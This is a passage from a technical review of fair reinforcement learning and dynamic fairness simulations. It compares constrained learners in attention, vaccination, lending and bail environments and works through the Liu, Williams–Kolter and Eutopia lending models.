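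In this harder version, the advantage correction earned clearly more than the reward penalty and left a smaller gap. CPO matched the advantage correction on fairness and earned more early in the run, but took two to three times as long to train as the PPO learners. The greedy rule had a smaller gap than the penalty learner even while it was failing, because the gap doesn't reflect poor performance that all sites share.

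Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the same environment. Over ten evaluation runs, the advantage correction gave the best short-term fairness, but its reward and long-term fairness were among the worst. F-PPO had the best long-term fairness, with high reward and a fairly low short-term gap. However, Hu and colleagues measured short-term fairness by whether every site received equal attention, whereas the first study measured it by whether an equal share of incidents was found at each site. If one site has three times as many incidents as another, equal attention will leave more incidents undiscovered there.

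The second environment is disease control. A learner has one vaccine dose per step to give to someone in a social network, here a well-known map of friendships in a karate club. A susceptible person with n infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)ⁿ, which is 75% for two neighbours. Infected people recover with probability 0.005 per step, so fewer than one in ten recover within a 20-step run. The reward is the share of people who are not infected. An algorithm splits the network into two communities, and the gap is the difference between them in

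doses given ÷ (new infections + 1)

Yu and colleagues found that, averaged over 200 trials, the penalty and the advantage correction produced equal rewards and reduced the gap to near zero, so the correction's added complexity brought no benefit. CPO was among the fairest methods but had the lowest reward. The PPO learners also outperformed a hand-written rule that vaccinates the people with the most neighbours.

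That last result, like any claim that reinforcement learning outperforms human-designed rules, depends on which rules are in the comparison. Hu and colleagues, also averaging 200 runs, used a hand-written rule that vaccinates the people with the most *infected* neighbours. It got a higher reward than every learner but was the least fair. The advantage correction had the smallest short-term gap and the lowest reward.

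### Guarantees and what they require

None of these experiments shows how a method will behave on a new problem. Yin and colleagues prove a guarantee for their multiplier method, L-UCBFair, in a setting where the learner can practise only on the real population. They measure two shortfalls over K runs of H steps each. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best rule that satisfies the constraint, and *distortion* is the total violation of the constraint. With high probability, both grow no faster than

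H² × √(d³K)

apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features needed to describe the dynamics. Because the bound grows with the square root of K, the average shortfall per run halves when the number of runs quadruples.

The guarantee needs several assumptions. At least one rule must satisfy the constraint by some margin. Rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in the d features, and those features must change smoothly with the action. The learner must observe the full state of the population, and how people respond must not change over time. Yin and colleagues concede that real settings often violate the linearity assumption. In their experiments, a neural network estimates features for which linearity holds approximately.

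Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is loose. A run of H steps cannot lose more than H units of reward, so the bound is informative only once the number of runs, K, exceeds about H²d³. With 150 steps per run and ten features, that threshold is 22.5 million runs. Distortion also sums violations across runs before setting negative totals to zero, so an unusually fair run can offset an unfair one.

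The experimental results are more encouraging. Yin and colleagues fitted a population to US census data and started it from 16 mixes of qualified and unqualified people. Lenders that optimised only the current round, with or without a fairness term, drove the groups' qualification rates apart. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 steered both groups towards high qualification, which later allowed more correct approvals. In another environment, where lenient approval lowers later qualification, L-UCBFair made fewer correct approvals at first but did better over the whole run. R-TD3 has no guarantee, but its average loss was lower than L-UCBFair's when the constraint was equal qualification rates.

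An early result shows how much harder learning becomes when the learner must be fair throughout. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) requires that a learner never favour one action over another unless the favoured action has a higher long-term reward. In hiring, a firm could target one group of applicants over another only if it knew that this group would benefit the firm more. The definition compares actions and doesn't mention equality between groups.

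The counterexample is a chain of states. The action "right" moves the learner one state along, and "left" sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the learner has reached the last state, it has no data showing whether "right" is better, so the fairness constraint requires it to choose between the two actions with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 "rights" in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. An unconstrained learner could reach the last state in 19 steps. The time the constrained learner needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

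Jabbari and colleagues then relax the fairness rule so that it only forbids favouring *substantially* worse actions. Training time no longer grows exponentially with the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With two actions, the factor 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ) is 1,024 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Fair training is therefore very slow when distant rewards carry a lot of weight. Simulation avoids this problem because nobody suffers from unfair decisions during training, but the problem returns if the lender keeps training the decision rule after deployment.

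### When people react to the rule itself

People may respond to the decision rule as a whole as well as to individual decisions. For instance, applicants may find out what a lender looks for and change their behaviour before applying. The rewards and transition probabilities then depend on the rule, and a rule that was best before people adapted may perform poorly afterwards.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two goals for this situation. A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would get more reward in the environment that the first rule has produced. A rule is *performatively optimal* if it gets the most reward when each rule is evaluated after the environment has adjusted to it.

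The paper's example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the learner picks a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always picking b is stable because θ is then zero, so both actions give ½ and the learner gains nothing by changing. Picking action a 25% of the time raises the average reward to its maximum, ½ + ε/8, which is 0.525 when ε is 0.2. This rule isn't stable, because b now gives 0.55 and a only 0.45. A learner that treated these rewards as fixed would switch to always picking b, and its average reward would fall back to 0.5.

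An institution that retrains its tool on last year's data behaves like that learner. It finds the best rule for the current population, deploys it, waits for people to adjust and repeats. Mandal and colleagues proved that this process settles on a stable rule if the environment responds smoothly and the training includes a strong enough *regularisation* term, which discourages extreme rules. With ten states, γ at 0.9 and a very mild response (a sensitivity of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions), the theorem applies only if the regularisation weight exceeds about two million, while the reward at each step is of the order of 1. Retraining may well settle with much less regularisation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

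Later work relaxed these conditions. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the population adjust slowly and retrain the rule on data from several deployments at once in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that all the earlier methods find only a stable rule, and aims for the optimal one.

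Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption by letting the learner draw a rule at random from a mixture at the start of each run. Such a mixture can always reach local stability, in any environment. But Mandal also constructs an environment in which every mixture falls at least a fixed amount short of global stability, where no other rule would earn more. If the transition probabilities vary only within a limited range from rule to rule, the learner can get close to global stability, but a gap remains however long it trains.

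In lending, a decision rule can pass the local test but fail the global one, because the local test gives weight only to situations that the current rule produces. Suppose a bank refuses everyone without a credit record, and a first loan to such a person loses money on average, but later loans to the same person would more than make up for it. Under the current rule nobody in this group gets a second loan, so the local test counts a single approval as a loss and leaves out the profit from approving these people repeatedly.

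How to train the simulated decision rule depends on whether the real institution plans ahead or just retrains its model. A learner trained across complete runs of a simulator that includes people's reactions can anticipate those reactions. If the bank under study only refits its model every year, using this learner will overstate the bank's foresight, so the study should also simulate the yearly refitting.

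### Learning only from the people it approves

Most training methods assume that the learner can measure the gap between groups. With selective labels it cannot, and the measured gap in true positive rates is always zero. Valdrighi and colleagues studied how this affects training by running several learners in a lending simulation and in a bail simulation based on the COMPAS data, each starting with 1,000 units of money. They set the limit on the gap at 0.05, measured in true positive rates for lending and in decision accuracy for bail.

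| Learner | Lending: true gap | Lending: money | Bail: true gap | Bail: money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only (PPO) | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 |
| Advantage correction | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 |
| Equal Long-term Benefit Rate | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 758 |
| FOCOPS, a general constrained learner | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 1,000 |
| Advantage correction with all outcomes visible | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 |
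| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 |

In lending, the three fairness methods without access to the missing outcomes behaved almost exactly like the learner that pursued only profit.

SELLF, the method Valdrighi and colleagues propose, trains a second model to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. It then measures the gap using real outcomes for approved people and guesses for the rest. When the gap concerns qualification rates, this gives

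measured gap = true gap + (refusal rate × error in group A) − (refusal rate × error in group B)

Suppose the bank refuses 50% of group A and 80% of group B, and the guesses about refused applicants are ten percentage points too optimistic in both groups. The error terms are then 5 points for A and 8 for B, so A's lead over B appears three points smaller than it is. Equal errors in the guesses still bias the estimated gap when the bank refuses one group more often.

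To keep this error small, SELLF also encourages overlap between the kinds of people the learner approves and those it refuses. It approves some applicants whom a profit-seeking lender would refuse, and their repayments improve the guesses. The theory requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval, but a variant that always refused anyone with an approval probability below 25% still kept the lending gap at 0.05. Fairness greatly reduced gains in this simulation. SELLF gained 246 units, compared with 625 for the profit-seeking lender. In a third simulation, of school admissions, no method got the gap in qualification rates below 0.12.

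### Tracing a gap that remains

When a gap persists after training, the researcher needs to know whether the learner is still causing it. To separate immediate from delayed effects, Lear and Zhang compare three versions of the simulation. The first uses the trained rule. In the second, which is artificial, people move between states as they would under the trained rule, but each step is credited only with the gain that a refusal would have brought. The third uses a rule that refuses everyone.

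Suppose members of group A gain 10, 5 and 2 points on average in the three versions, and members of group B gain 4, 3 and 1. Under the trained rule, the groups differ by 6 points (10 − 4). The immediate effect adds 5 points for group A (10 − 5) and 1 for group B (4 − 3), which accounts for 4 of the 6. The delayed effect adds 3 points for group A (5 − 2) and 2 for group B (3 − 1), which accounts for 1 more. The remaining point is the difference between the groups when the lender refuses everyone (2 − 1).

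In Lear and Zhang's experiments, training reduced the immediate part of the gap more effectively than the delayed part. This fits how the algorithms work, since they learn the immediate consequences of a decision more easily than the delayed ones. If most of the remaining gap is delayed, a researcher could try longer runs or a higher γ before concluding that the lender cannot close it.

### Several decision-makers at once

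Some gaps cannot be closed by any single institution. Lazri and colleagues built MAFE, three environments with several learners each. In the healthcare environment, an insurer sets prices, a hospital allocates beds and a central planner divides a budget among hospitals, public health and insurance subsidies. In the loan environment, separate learners approve loans, pay them out and manage the debt. In the education environment, four learners control university admissions, the university's budget, salaries and public spending.

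In the published experiments, all the learners share one objective, a weighted sum of rewards and penalties for gaps between groups. The training algorithm uses repeated sampling rather than policy gradients. It draws settings for all the learners at random, runs a complete simulation with each draw, and keeps the draws with the highest scores. It then draws new settings from a distribution fitted to the ones it kept, and repeats. This is easy to program and works with any simulator, but a single score for the whole system doesn't show how much each learner contributed.

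Before training, Lazri and colleagues checked that the available actions could make a difference. They ran each environment on five random seeds, with and without a fixed intervention such as 20% debt relief or universal health insurance, and found improvements in each case. This test is useful because a learner cannot close a gap that none of its actions affects. However, some of the interventions were unrealistically generous, including unlimited public health spending.

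They also left out parts of the objective. In the education environment, when learners trained only on direct rewards such as profit, the rate-based goals, which are ratios, worsened before recovering to about their starting level. The omission mattered less in healthcare because the insurer profits when many people are insured and healthy. That alignment is built into the environment, and an insurer that could turn away sick customers might have learned to behave quite differently. The experiments also make the generous assumption that the institutions share an objective. Lazri and colleagues note that the framework allows competing goals, which would be a more demanding test.

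### How training goes wrong

The easiest way to satisfy many fairness constraints is to give everyone the same decision. Approving all applicants makes the true positive rate 100% in both groups, and refusing them all makes it 0% in both. Valdrighi and colleagues saw a version of this when they gave too much weight to the part of SELLF that encourages exploration, and the learner approved too many people. Under a constraint on accuracy, this setting produced the largest true gap of the five they tried.

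FOCOPS failed in the opposite way in the bail simulation. Its balance stayed at exactly 1,000 in every run. Each release on bail either earns 0.1 or costs 0.9, so an unchanged balance means that the learner jailed everyone. This policy was also unfair by the chosen measure, with a gap of 0.13 between the groups. Jailing is the right decision only for people who would reoffend, so the gap equals the difference between the groups' reoffending rates. Plotting each group's approval rate next to the gap makes both failures easy to see.

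A Lagrange multiplier can also fall to zero. This is harmless if the learner satisfies the constraint without a penalty, but it can also result from faulty measurement. For example, suppose a lender checks true positive rates only among approved applicants, with η at 10, ω at 0.05 and ν at 2. The measured gap is always zero, so ν drops by 0.5 per cycle and reaches zero after four cycles. From then on the lender optimizes only for profit, while the gap recorded in the training log remains zero. In a simulation, the researcher can detect this error by computing the gap from everyone's true qualifications, including those the learner never observes.

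Flaws in the simulator are harder to spot when the learner exploits them, because its score looks excellent. In the disease environment, a dose given to someone who is already infected has no medical effect but still counts in the fairness measure. Suppose two communities have each had five new infections, and the first has received three doses and the second has received one. The ratios of doses to new infections plus one are 3/6 and 1/6, so two useless doses to the second community would close the gap. Counting only doses that reach susceptible people would remove the loophole. The attention environment has a different flaw because it rewards finding incidents more than preventing them. Yu and colleagues caution that their method is optimal only under the chosen definitions of reward and fairness. Watching a few complete runs, person by person, is often the quickest way to find behaviour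 that exploits these flaws.

Finally, two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different rules. Lear and Zhang found so much variation that they trained every method several times and averaged the results, but an average can hide an unfair rule. If nine seeds end with a gap of 0.01 and the tenth with 0.41, the mean is 0.05 and the method appears to meet a limit of 0.05, even though one lender in ten far exceeds it. Running one trained rule many times doesn't reveal this, because it measures only the randomness after training. The attention and disease experiments used 10 and 200 such evaluation runs, respectively, so their rankings could change with new training seeds.

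## What lending simulations predict

Lending simulations predict different effects from fairness constraints, mostly because their assumptions about defaults, refusals and who applies differ. A constraint lowers a disadvantaged group's credit scores in one model, makes two groups equal in another and changes almost nothing in a third.

### When a loan helps the borrower

The simulation in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* covers one round of lending. A borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score, one who defaults loses 150, and a refusal changes nothing. If ρ is the chance of repaying, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

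75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive when ρ is above two-thirds. In the main version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If a repaid loan earns it 1 unit, its average profit is

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

which is positive when ρ is above 80%. Loans to people whose chance lies between 67% and 80% therefore help the borrower but cost the bank money. Below 67%, a loan hurts both.

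In this model, a bank that pursues only profit never lowers a group's average score, because it requires a higher chance of repayment than the two-thirds at which a loan leaves a borrower's expected score unchanged. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the bank's cut-off is stricter, on the grounds that a bank risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. But a lender that loses the full amount on a default breaks even at a repayment chance of 1/(1 + interest rate), which drops below two-thirds once the interest rate exceeds 50%. A lender charging more than that could profit from loans that lower its customers' scores on average.

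If the bank approves a group's members from the highest score down, the group's average score rises with each loan until the next person's chance of repaying is two-thirds, and then falls. If the bank continues far enough, the group ends up worse off than if it had received no loans. Liu and colleagues call this *active harm*. They use *relative harm* for a group that does worse than it would have under a bank that pursued only profit.

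### Where each constraint helps or harms

An invented example shows how a constraint moves the bank along this curve. The table gives counts per 100 members of each group, and group B is disadvantaged.

| Chance of repaying | Average score change per loan | Bank's average profit per loan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 60 | 10 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 | 20 | 30 |
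| 10% | −127.5 | −3.5 | 10 | 40 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 60% of group A and 10% of group B. Demographic parity requires the bank to use one approval rate for both groups. Raising that rate adds more of group A's best borrowers, who each earn the bank 0.5, but also more of group B's weaker borrowers, who each lose it up to 1.5.

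The bank's choice depends on how large group B is. If group B makes up 18% of the population, the profit on group A outweighs the loss on group B (0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41, against 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.27), so the bank approves 60% of each group. If group B makes up 30%, the loss outweighs the profit (0.45 against 0.35), so the bank approves only 30% of each group.

Equal opportunity works in a similar way. When group B is small, the bank approves all of group A's best borrowers, who make up 75% of the people in group A who would repay. To approve 75% of the people in group B who would repay, it must approve 47 out of 100 people, including 17 with only a 50% chance of repaying.

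| Rule | Approved in B, if B is 18% of people | Average score change in B | Approved in B, if B is 30% of people | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 10% | +5.25 | 10% | +5.25 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | −4.50 | 30% | +6.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 47% | +0.38 | 30% | +6.75 |

The same constraint on the same kinds of people can help or harm them, depending only on the size of the group. When group B is small, demographic parity harms it, while equal opportunity leaves the average score almost unchanged. When group B is larger, both constraints give it the best available result, but the bank achieves parity partly by refusing half of group A's best borrowers.

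Liu and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Under mild conditions, either constraint can cause active harm when the protected group is a small enough share of the population. Neither constraint is always better for that group. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to approve fewer of its members than a profit-seeking bank would. Suppose 30% of a group are very reliable and the rest would never repay. A profit-seeking bank approves all the reliable members, so the group's true positive rate is 100%, and the bank can comply with equal opportunity by turning some of them away.

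Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to see which case real data resembled. They used separate repayment rates for Black and white people and set the population at 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity changed that average about as much as profit-seeking did, and neither lowered it.

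When the simulated cost of a default rose to ten times the profit from a repaid loan, none of the three rules caused active harm. The bank now needed about a 91% chance of repayment to break even, up from 80%. A bank this cautious lends to fewer white applicants, so demographic parity requires fewer loans to Black applicants. A regulator would therefore need to know the bank's profit margins to predict whether the constraint would hurt anyone.

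### What the one-step model leaves open

Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. This bank lends the group too little, so a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help. In the invented example, a bank that mistook group B's 90% borrowers for 70% ones would approve nobody in the group, and almost any increase in lending would be an improvement.

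One proposal is to drop the fairness constraint and maximise the disadvantaged group's average score change, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, this means approving 30% of group B, whatever its share of the population. The group's average score rises by 6.75 points, and the bank loses 0.10 units of profit per member of the group. However, the bank would have to know how loans change scores, and it could do harm if it were wrong.

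The result also depends on assuming that a refusal leaves a credit score unchanged. The paper notes that a refused application can slightly lower a real score, and its equations allow for this. Suppose a refusal cost 50 points, perhaps because the person turned to a worse lender. A loan would then be better for the person's expected score than a refusal whenever 225ρ − 150 is above −50, which happens when ρ is above 44%. Lending to people with a 50% chance of repaying would still lower their scores on average, but by less than refusing them.

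### Lending over many rounds

Google extended the model to 100 steps in its ML-fairness-gym. Borrowers could return for more loans, their scores rose or fell with each repayment or default, and the lender learned its cut-offs from the loans it had made. The lender bound by equal opportunity sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-seeking lender did, which lowered that group's credit scores and widened the gap between the groups.

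Overlending does more harm when it is repeated. With the score changes used by Liu and colleagues, a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 points per loan on average. Ten such loans would lower the score by an average of 375 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. The loss would be larger if the chance of repaying fell along with the score.

Some of the extra loans to the disadvantaged group lowered its credit scores. Those loans count in the lender's favour only if borrowers gained something not reflected in a credit score, such as a car that lets them keep a job. The simulation doesn't include any such gain.

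Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, reached a more favourable conclusion about fairness constraints. In their model, each group has an average chance of repaying, which changes after every round:

next average = β × p × m + ν × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the group that receives loans, and m is their average chance of repaying. ν is the level towards which refusals pull the group, and β, which is at most 1, makes the damage from failed loans outweigh the benefit of repaid ones. A loan to someone with repayment chance x adds βx to the sum and a refusal adds ν, so lending is better for the group than refusing whenever x is above ν/β.

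Suppose β is 0.95 and ν is 0.35, so this cut-off is about 37%. The average repayment chance is 60% in group A and 45% in group B. The bank approves the best half of group A but only the best tenth of group B, and the approved applicants in each group have an average repayment chance of 90%.

| | Group A | Group B, best tenth approved | Group B, better half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average now | 60% | 45% | 45% |
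| Average among those approved | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Average next round | 60.3% | 40.1% | 46.0% |

Approving only the best tenth of group B widens the gap from 15 to about 20 percentage points. Demographic parity, which requires the bank to approve half of each group, narrows it slightly.

Williams and Kolter showed that a lender maximising its returns separately for each group can drive the groups permanently apart, so that each group's final position depends on where it started. The groups instead converge to the same distribution under any of the fairness constraints they studied, which include demographic parity and equal opportunity.

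The family also includes a "blind" lender that uses one cut-off for everyone. This affects the comparison with Liu and colleagues' paper, because the profit-seeking bank there also uses a single cut-off and would count as fair in this family, although their paper treats it as unconstrained.

The convergence result also depends on both groups having the same β and ν. If two groups start apart but respond identically, nothing sustains the gap between them, so a rule that treats them alike can close it. When Zhang and colleagues let the groups respond differently, equal treatment could leave a permanent gap.

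If the lender misjudges repayment chances by different amounts in the two groups, even the fair rules in Williams and Kolter's model almost never make the groups equal. This is compatible with the finding that underestimating a group makes a constraint more likely to help, because a constraint can leave a group better off than a profit-seeking bank would and still fail to close the gap.

### Eutopia's population

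In the models above, a group's past treatment does not affect how often its members apply. Palit and colleagues added this effect in the simulator Eutopia. It starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, each with wealth between $10,000 and $200,000. Women start with $13,200 less on average.

Each person requests a fixed amount, averaging about $30,000. The lender charges 18% interest, and a borrower who repays keeps a further 17% of the loan as profit from investing it. For a $30,000 loan, the possible results are:

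| Result | Change in borrower's wealth | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | +$5,100 | +$5,400 |
| Approved and defaulted | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Refused | $0 | $0 |

The chance of default runs from 25% for the poorest member of each group to 5% for the richest, and it stays fixed even if the person becomes wealthy. Because the simulation ranks people within each group, men and women have the same spread of risk. The lender breaks even on a borrower with a 15.3% chance of default (0.18/1.18), so a lender that knew everyone's risk would approve the safest 51% of each group.

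The groups differ in how often they apply. A group's basic application rate is

4 × max(0.5, 2 × (1 + 2 × (r − 1)))

where r is the group's average wealth divided by the average of the two groups. With equal wealth, each group has a rate of 8 per unit of time. If men are 10% above the average and women 10% below it, the rates become 9.6 and 6.4, so men apply 50% more often.

Every approval also raises the group's application rate by 0.3, an effect that fades within a few units of time. Refusals do not raise the rate. With these settings, a single approval leads directly to fewer than 0.25 extra applications, so most of the difference between the groups comes from relative wealth. The richer group applies more often, receives more loans and becomes richer.

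Palit and colleagues first tested this feedback with fixed rules. When the lender approved everyone, men's wealth grew 10.2 times as fast as women's. When it knew every applicant's risk and approved only profitable loans, the ratio was still 8.8. Neither rule used gender. Refusing everyone produced the smallest final gap, keeping it at $13,200, so a small gap alone does not show that a lender is benefiting anyone.

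### Six objectives and two kinds of learner

Six versions of the learner pursued profit together with a fairness objective. The objective concerned the gap between the groups, the worse-off group's result or the total across the groups, each measured in either average wealth or true positive rates. A seventh version had no fairness objective.

Palit and colleagues compared an ordinary learner, which treats the population as fixed, with a performative learner, which accounts for how its decision rule will change people's wealth and applications. Each trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps and then made decisions for 3,000 more while continuing to learn. Wealth carried over from one episode to the next. The table gives the performative learner's results as means ± standard deviations over ten random seeds. The growth ratio is men's average gain in wealth divided by women's.

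| Objective | Wealth gap ($ thousand) | Growth ratio | Profit (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest wealth gap, fixed weight | 46.5 ± 82 | 1.05 | 4.9 |
| Smallest wealth gap, adjusting weight | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Poorer group's wealth | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Total wealth | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 | 4.7 |
| Equal true positive rates | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 | 7.4 |
| Lower true positive rate | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 | 6.7 |
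| Total of true positive rates | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 | 6.8 |
| No fairness term | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 | 7.5 |

Penalising the wealth gap kept the groups closest together. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, did little better than having no fairness term. The learner soon satisfied it, and the weight on fairness then fell almost to zero while the learner optimised for profit.

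Maximising the poorer group's wealth produced the widest gap, in women's favour. The learner first favoured women, who overtook men. It later approved nearly everyone, but women stayed ahead because of the application rates.

The published gaps and ratios also imply each group's average gain. With no fairness term, men gained about $1.49 million and women $320,000. Under equal opportunity, the gains were about $1.43 million and $360,000. With the fixed penalty on the wealth gap, they were about $770,000 and $740,000. Compared with no fairness term, the penalty more than doubled women's gains, cut men's by nearly half, and reduced the total across the two groups by about a sixth. The remaining gap of $46,500 is more than three times the starting gap, but only about 6% of the average person's gain.

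The first two rows differ only in how the researchers set the weight on fairness. Palit and colleagues report the fixed-weight version as their main result and say that it keeps two-thirds of the unconstrained lender's profit. For the other five objectives, they report versions in which the weight adjusts during the run. When the weight on the wealth gap also adjusts, profit falls to 1.3 million, about a sixth of the unconstrained figure. Keeping most of the profit under the fairness objective therefore depends on choosing a good weight in advance.

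### How much the performative learner adds

The ordinary learner did much worse. Under five of the six objectives, it approved at least 95% of applications from both groups, earned about 1.1 million and ended with a growth ratio above 10. When it penalised the wealth gap, it earned 0.37 million and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

These results don't establish that a lender must anticipate people's responses. Even with no fairness term, the ordinary learner earned only 1.1 million, about the same as approving everyone, so it had failed at basic credit selection. Soft actor-critic, a stronger ordinary algorithm, earned 5.3 million with a penalty on the wealth gap, and ended with a gap of $8,000 and a growth ratio of 0.97. This beats the performative learner's best result on all three measures.

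Palit and colleagues exclude soft actor-critic from their main comparison because it learned nearly the same score cut-off whatever its objective. That is a good reason to doubt that the fairness term influenced the cut-off, but the result still contradicts their claim that long-term equity requires a performative learner.

The same approval rates can also lead to very different wealth gaps. The algorithm approved 53% of men's applications and 55% of women's under two objectives, but the average wealth gap was $8,000 when it penalised that gap and $1.5 million when it penalised the gap in true positive rates. Once one group is ahead, it applies more often and its lead grows, so the timing of a small advantage can matter more than the overall approval rate.

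Both kinds of learner also had information that a real lender would lack. Eutopia hides the outcomes of refused applicants, but it computes the training reward from the true chance of default of every applicant, refused or not. The performative learner also uses the simulator's own equations to predict how wealth and applications will change. A bank would have to estimate those equations from data, and its estimates could be wrong.

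### Who gets no loan and who stops applying

Palit and colleagues also counted the loans each person received. Under equal opportunity, 24% of men and 21% of women never received a loan. With the fixed penalty on the wealth gap, the figure was 1% in each group, and with the adjusting penalty it was zero.

| Performative learner | Never received a loan (men, women) | Loans per person (men, women) | Share of loans going to the most-served tenth (men, women) |
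|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest wealth gap, fixed weight | 1%, 1% | 174, 161 | 21%, 20% |
| Smallest wealth gap, adjusting weight | 0%, 0% | 243, 227 | 12%, 13% |
| Equal true positive rates | 24%, 21% | 318, 80 | 18%, 20% |

Under equal opportunity, the lender approved 65% of each group's applications, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. Women applied less often as their relative wealth fell. With the fixed wealth penalty, men filed 3.5 million applications and women 3.3 million, and the lender approved almost the same share of both.

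The fixed-weight lender earned more than the adjusting lender because it was more selective. It approved 58 to 59% of applications, and 11 to 12% of its loans defaulted. The adjusting lender approved about 75%, and 14.5% of its loans defaulted. The fixed-weight lender still reached almost everyone, but it spread its loans less evenly.

Eutopia's definition of equal opportunity may explain part of the exclusion. A person counts as creditworthy only if their starting wealth is at least $105,000, but even the riskiest person in the simulation has a 75% chance of repaying. The lender can therefore meet the constraint while refusing many people who would probably repay. If the true positive rate covered everyone who would repay, as in Liu and colleagues' work, the constraint might exclude fewer people. A researcher could test this by changing the creditworthiness label and rerunning the simulation.

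These women also differ from the applicants in the simulation by Dankloff and colleagues, where individuals leave after refusals they consider unfair. Eutopia sets one application rate for the whole group, so a woman who has repaid every loan applies less often when women as a whole fall behind.

### Why the models disagree

Palit and colleagues say Eutopia reproduces the delayed impact of fairness that Liu and colleagues described, but the two results have different causes. In Liu and colleagues' one-step model, a constraint can make a group worse off by pushing the bank to lend to people likely to default. In Eutopia, equal opportunity left women slightly better off than no constraint did, but it failed because it barely reduced the difference in application rates.

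| | Liu and colleagues | Williams and Kolter | Palit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a default | lowers the borrower's score | lowers the group's average | none on wealth |
| Effect of a refusal | none | pulls the group towards ν | none on wealth |
| A loan helps if the chance of repaying is above | 67% | ν/β (37% in the example) | 0% |
| Do past decisions change who applies? | no | no | yes |
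| Chances of repaying | lower in one group | lower in one group at first | same spread in both groups |

In Eutopia, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan helps the borrower on average and never makes them poorer. This favours objectives that spread loans widely, although a lender that approves everyone may lose profit or widen the gap between groups.

Adding a penalty for default would change this only if the penalty were large. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a default hurts the borrower twice as much as a repayment helps, so a loan is harmful on average when the chance of repaying is below 67%. Everyone in Eutopia has at least a 75% chance of repaying, so no loan there would hurt its borrower on average under the same penalty.

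For the riskiest borrowers, harm would begin only when a default cost them more than 51% of the loan, or $15,300 on a loan of $30,000. For a borrower with the average default risk of 15%, the threshold would be about 96%. A better test of overlending would include people who are much more likely to default and a penalty for defaulting.

The one-step model, by contrast, includes the damage from default but not the effect of lending on later applications, so it cannot show a group gradually ceasing to apply. If both effects are strong in a real market, a lender could harm a group through loans its members can't repay and also lose the group's creditworthy applicants. None of these models shows how the two effects would combine.

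### Random seeds and invented borrowers

Results in Eutopia also varied widely between runs. When the objective was the lower of the two true positive rates, the wealth gap averaged $208,000, with a standard deviation of $1.33 million. Men finished ahead under some seeds and women under others, so the gaps partly cancelled out in the average.

The same problem affects the wealth-gap objective. With the adjusting weight, the reported gap of $72,000 is the difference between the groups after averaging over all ten seeds, but the average size of the gap within a single run was $252,000. For the fixed weight, Palit and colleagues report only the difference after averaging over seeds, $46,500. Its standard deviation of $82,000 suggests that the typical gap within a run was larger than $46,500.

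They also varied two of the simulator's settings while using the adjusting weight. Doubling the strength of the population's response to lending raised the average gap within a run from $252,000 to $1.2 million, with a standard deviation almost as large because some runs stayed balanced and others did not. Halving the women's initial disadvantage also raised the average gap, to $497,000, which is hard to explain except as random variation. Only two of the changes they tested had effects clearly larger than the variation between seeds, so ten runs are too few to rank objectives with similar results.

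Palit and colleagues based the borrowers in Eutopia on a census dataset, not loan records. They estimated each person's chance of earning more than $50,000 and converted it into starting wealth. They drew the loan amounts at random and assigned default risk by rank. The simulation therefore has realistic income differences between men and women, but its default rates and returns on borrowing are assumptions.

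Some of these could come from data. The 2003 credit scores used by Liu and colleagues include real defaults, and *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) bases a simulation on US mortgage data from HMDA, the public record of home-loan applications, and from the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Application records like HMDA's could also help test whether a group applies more often as its relative wealth rises, the assumption that drives the growing gap in Eutopia.

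## What policing simulations predict

In most policing simulations, as in the stigma-field model, patrols change the crime records but not the people, and those records guide the next patrols. The stigma-field model moved officers by an invented rule, but later studies have used forecasting methods that police forces have bought.

### Oakland's drug records

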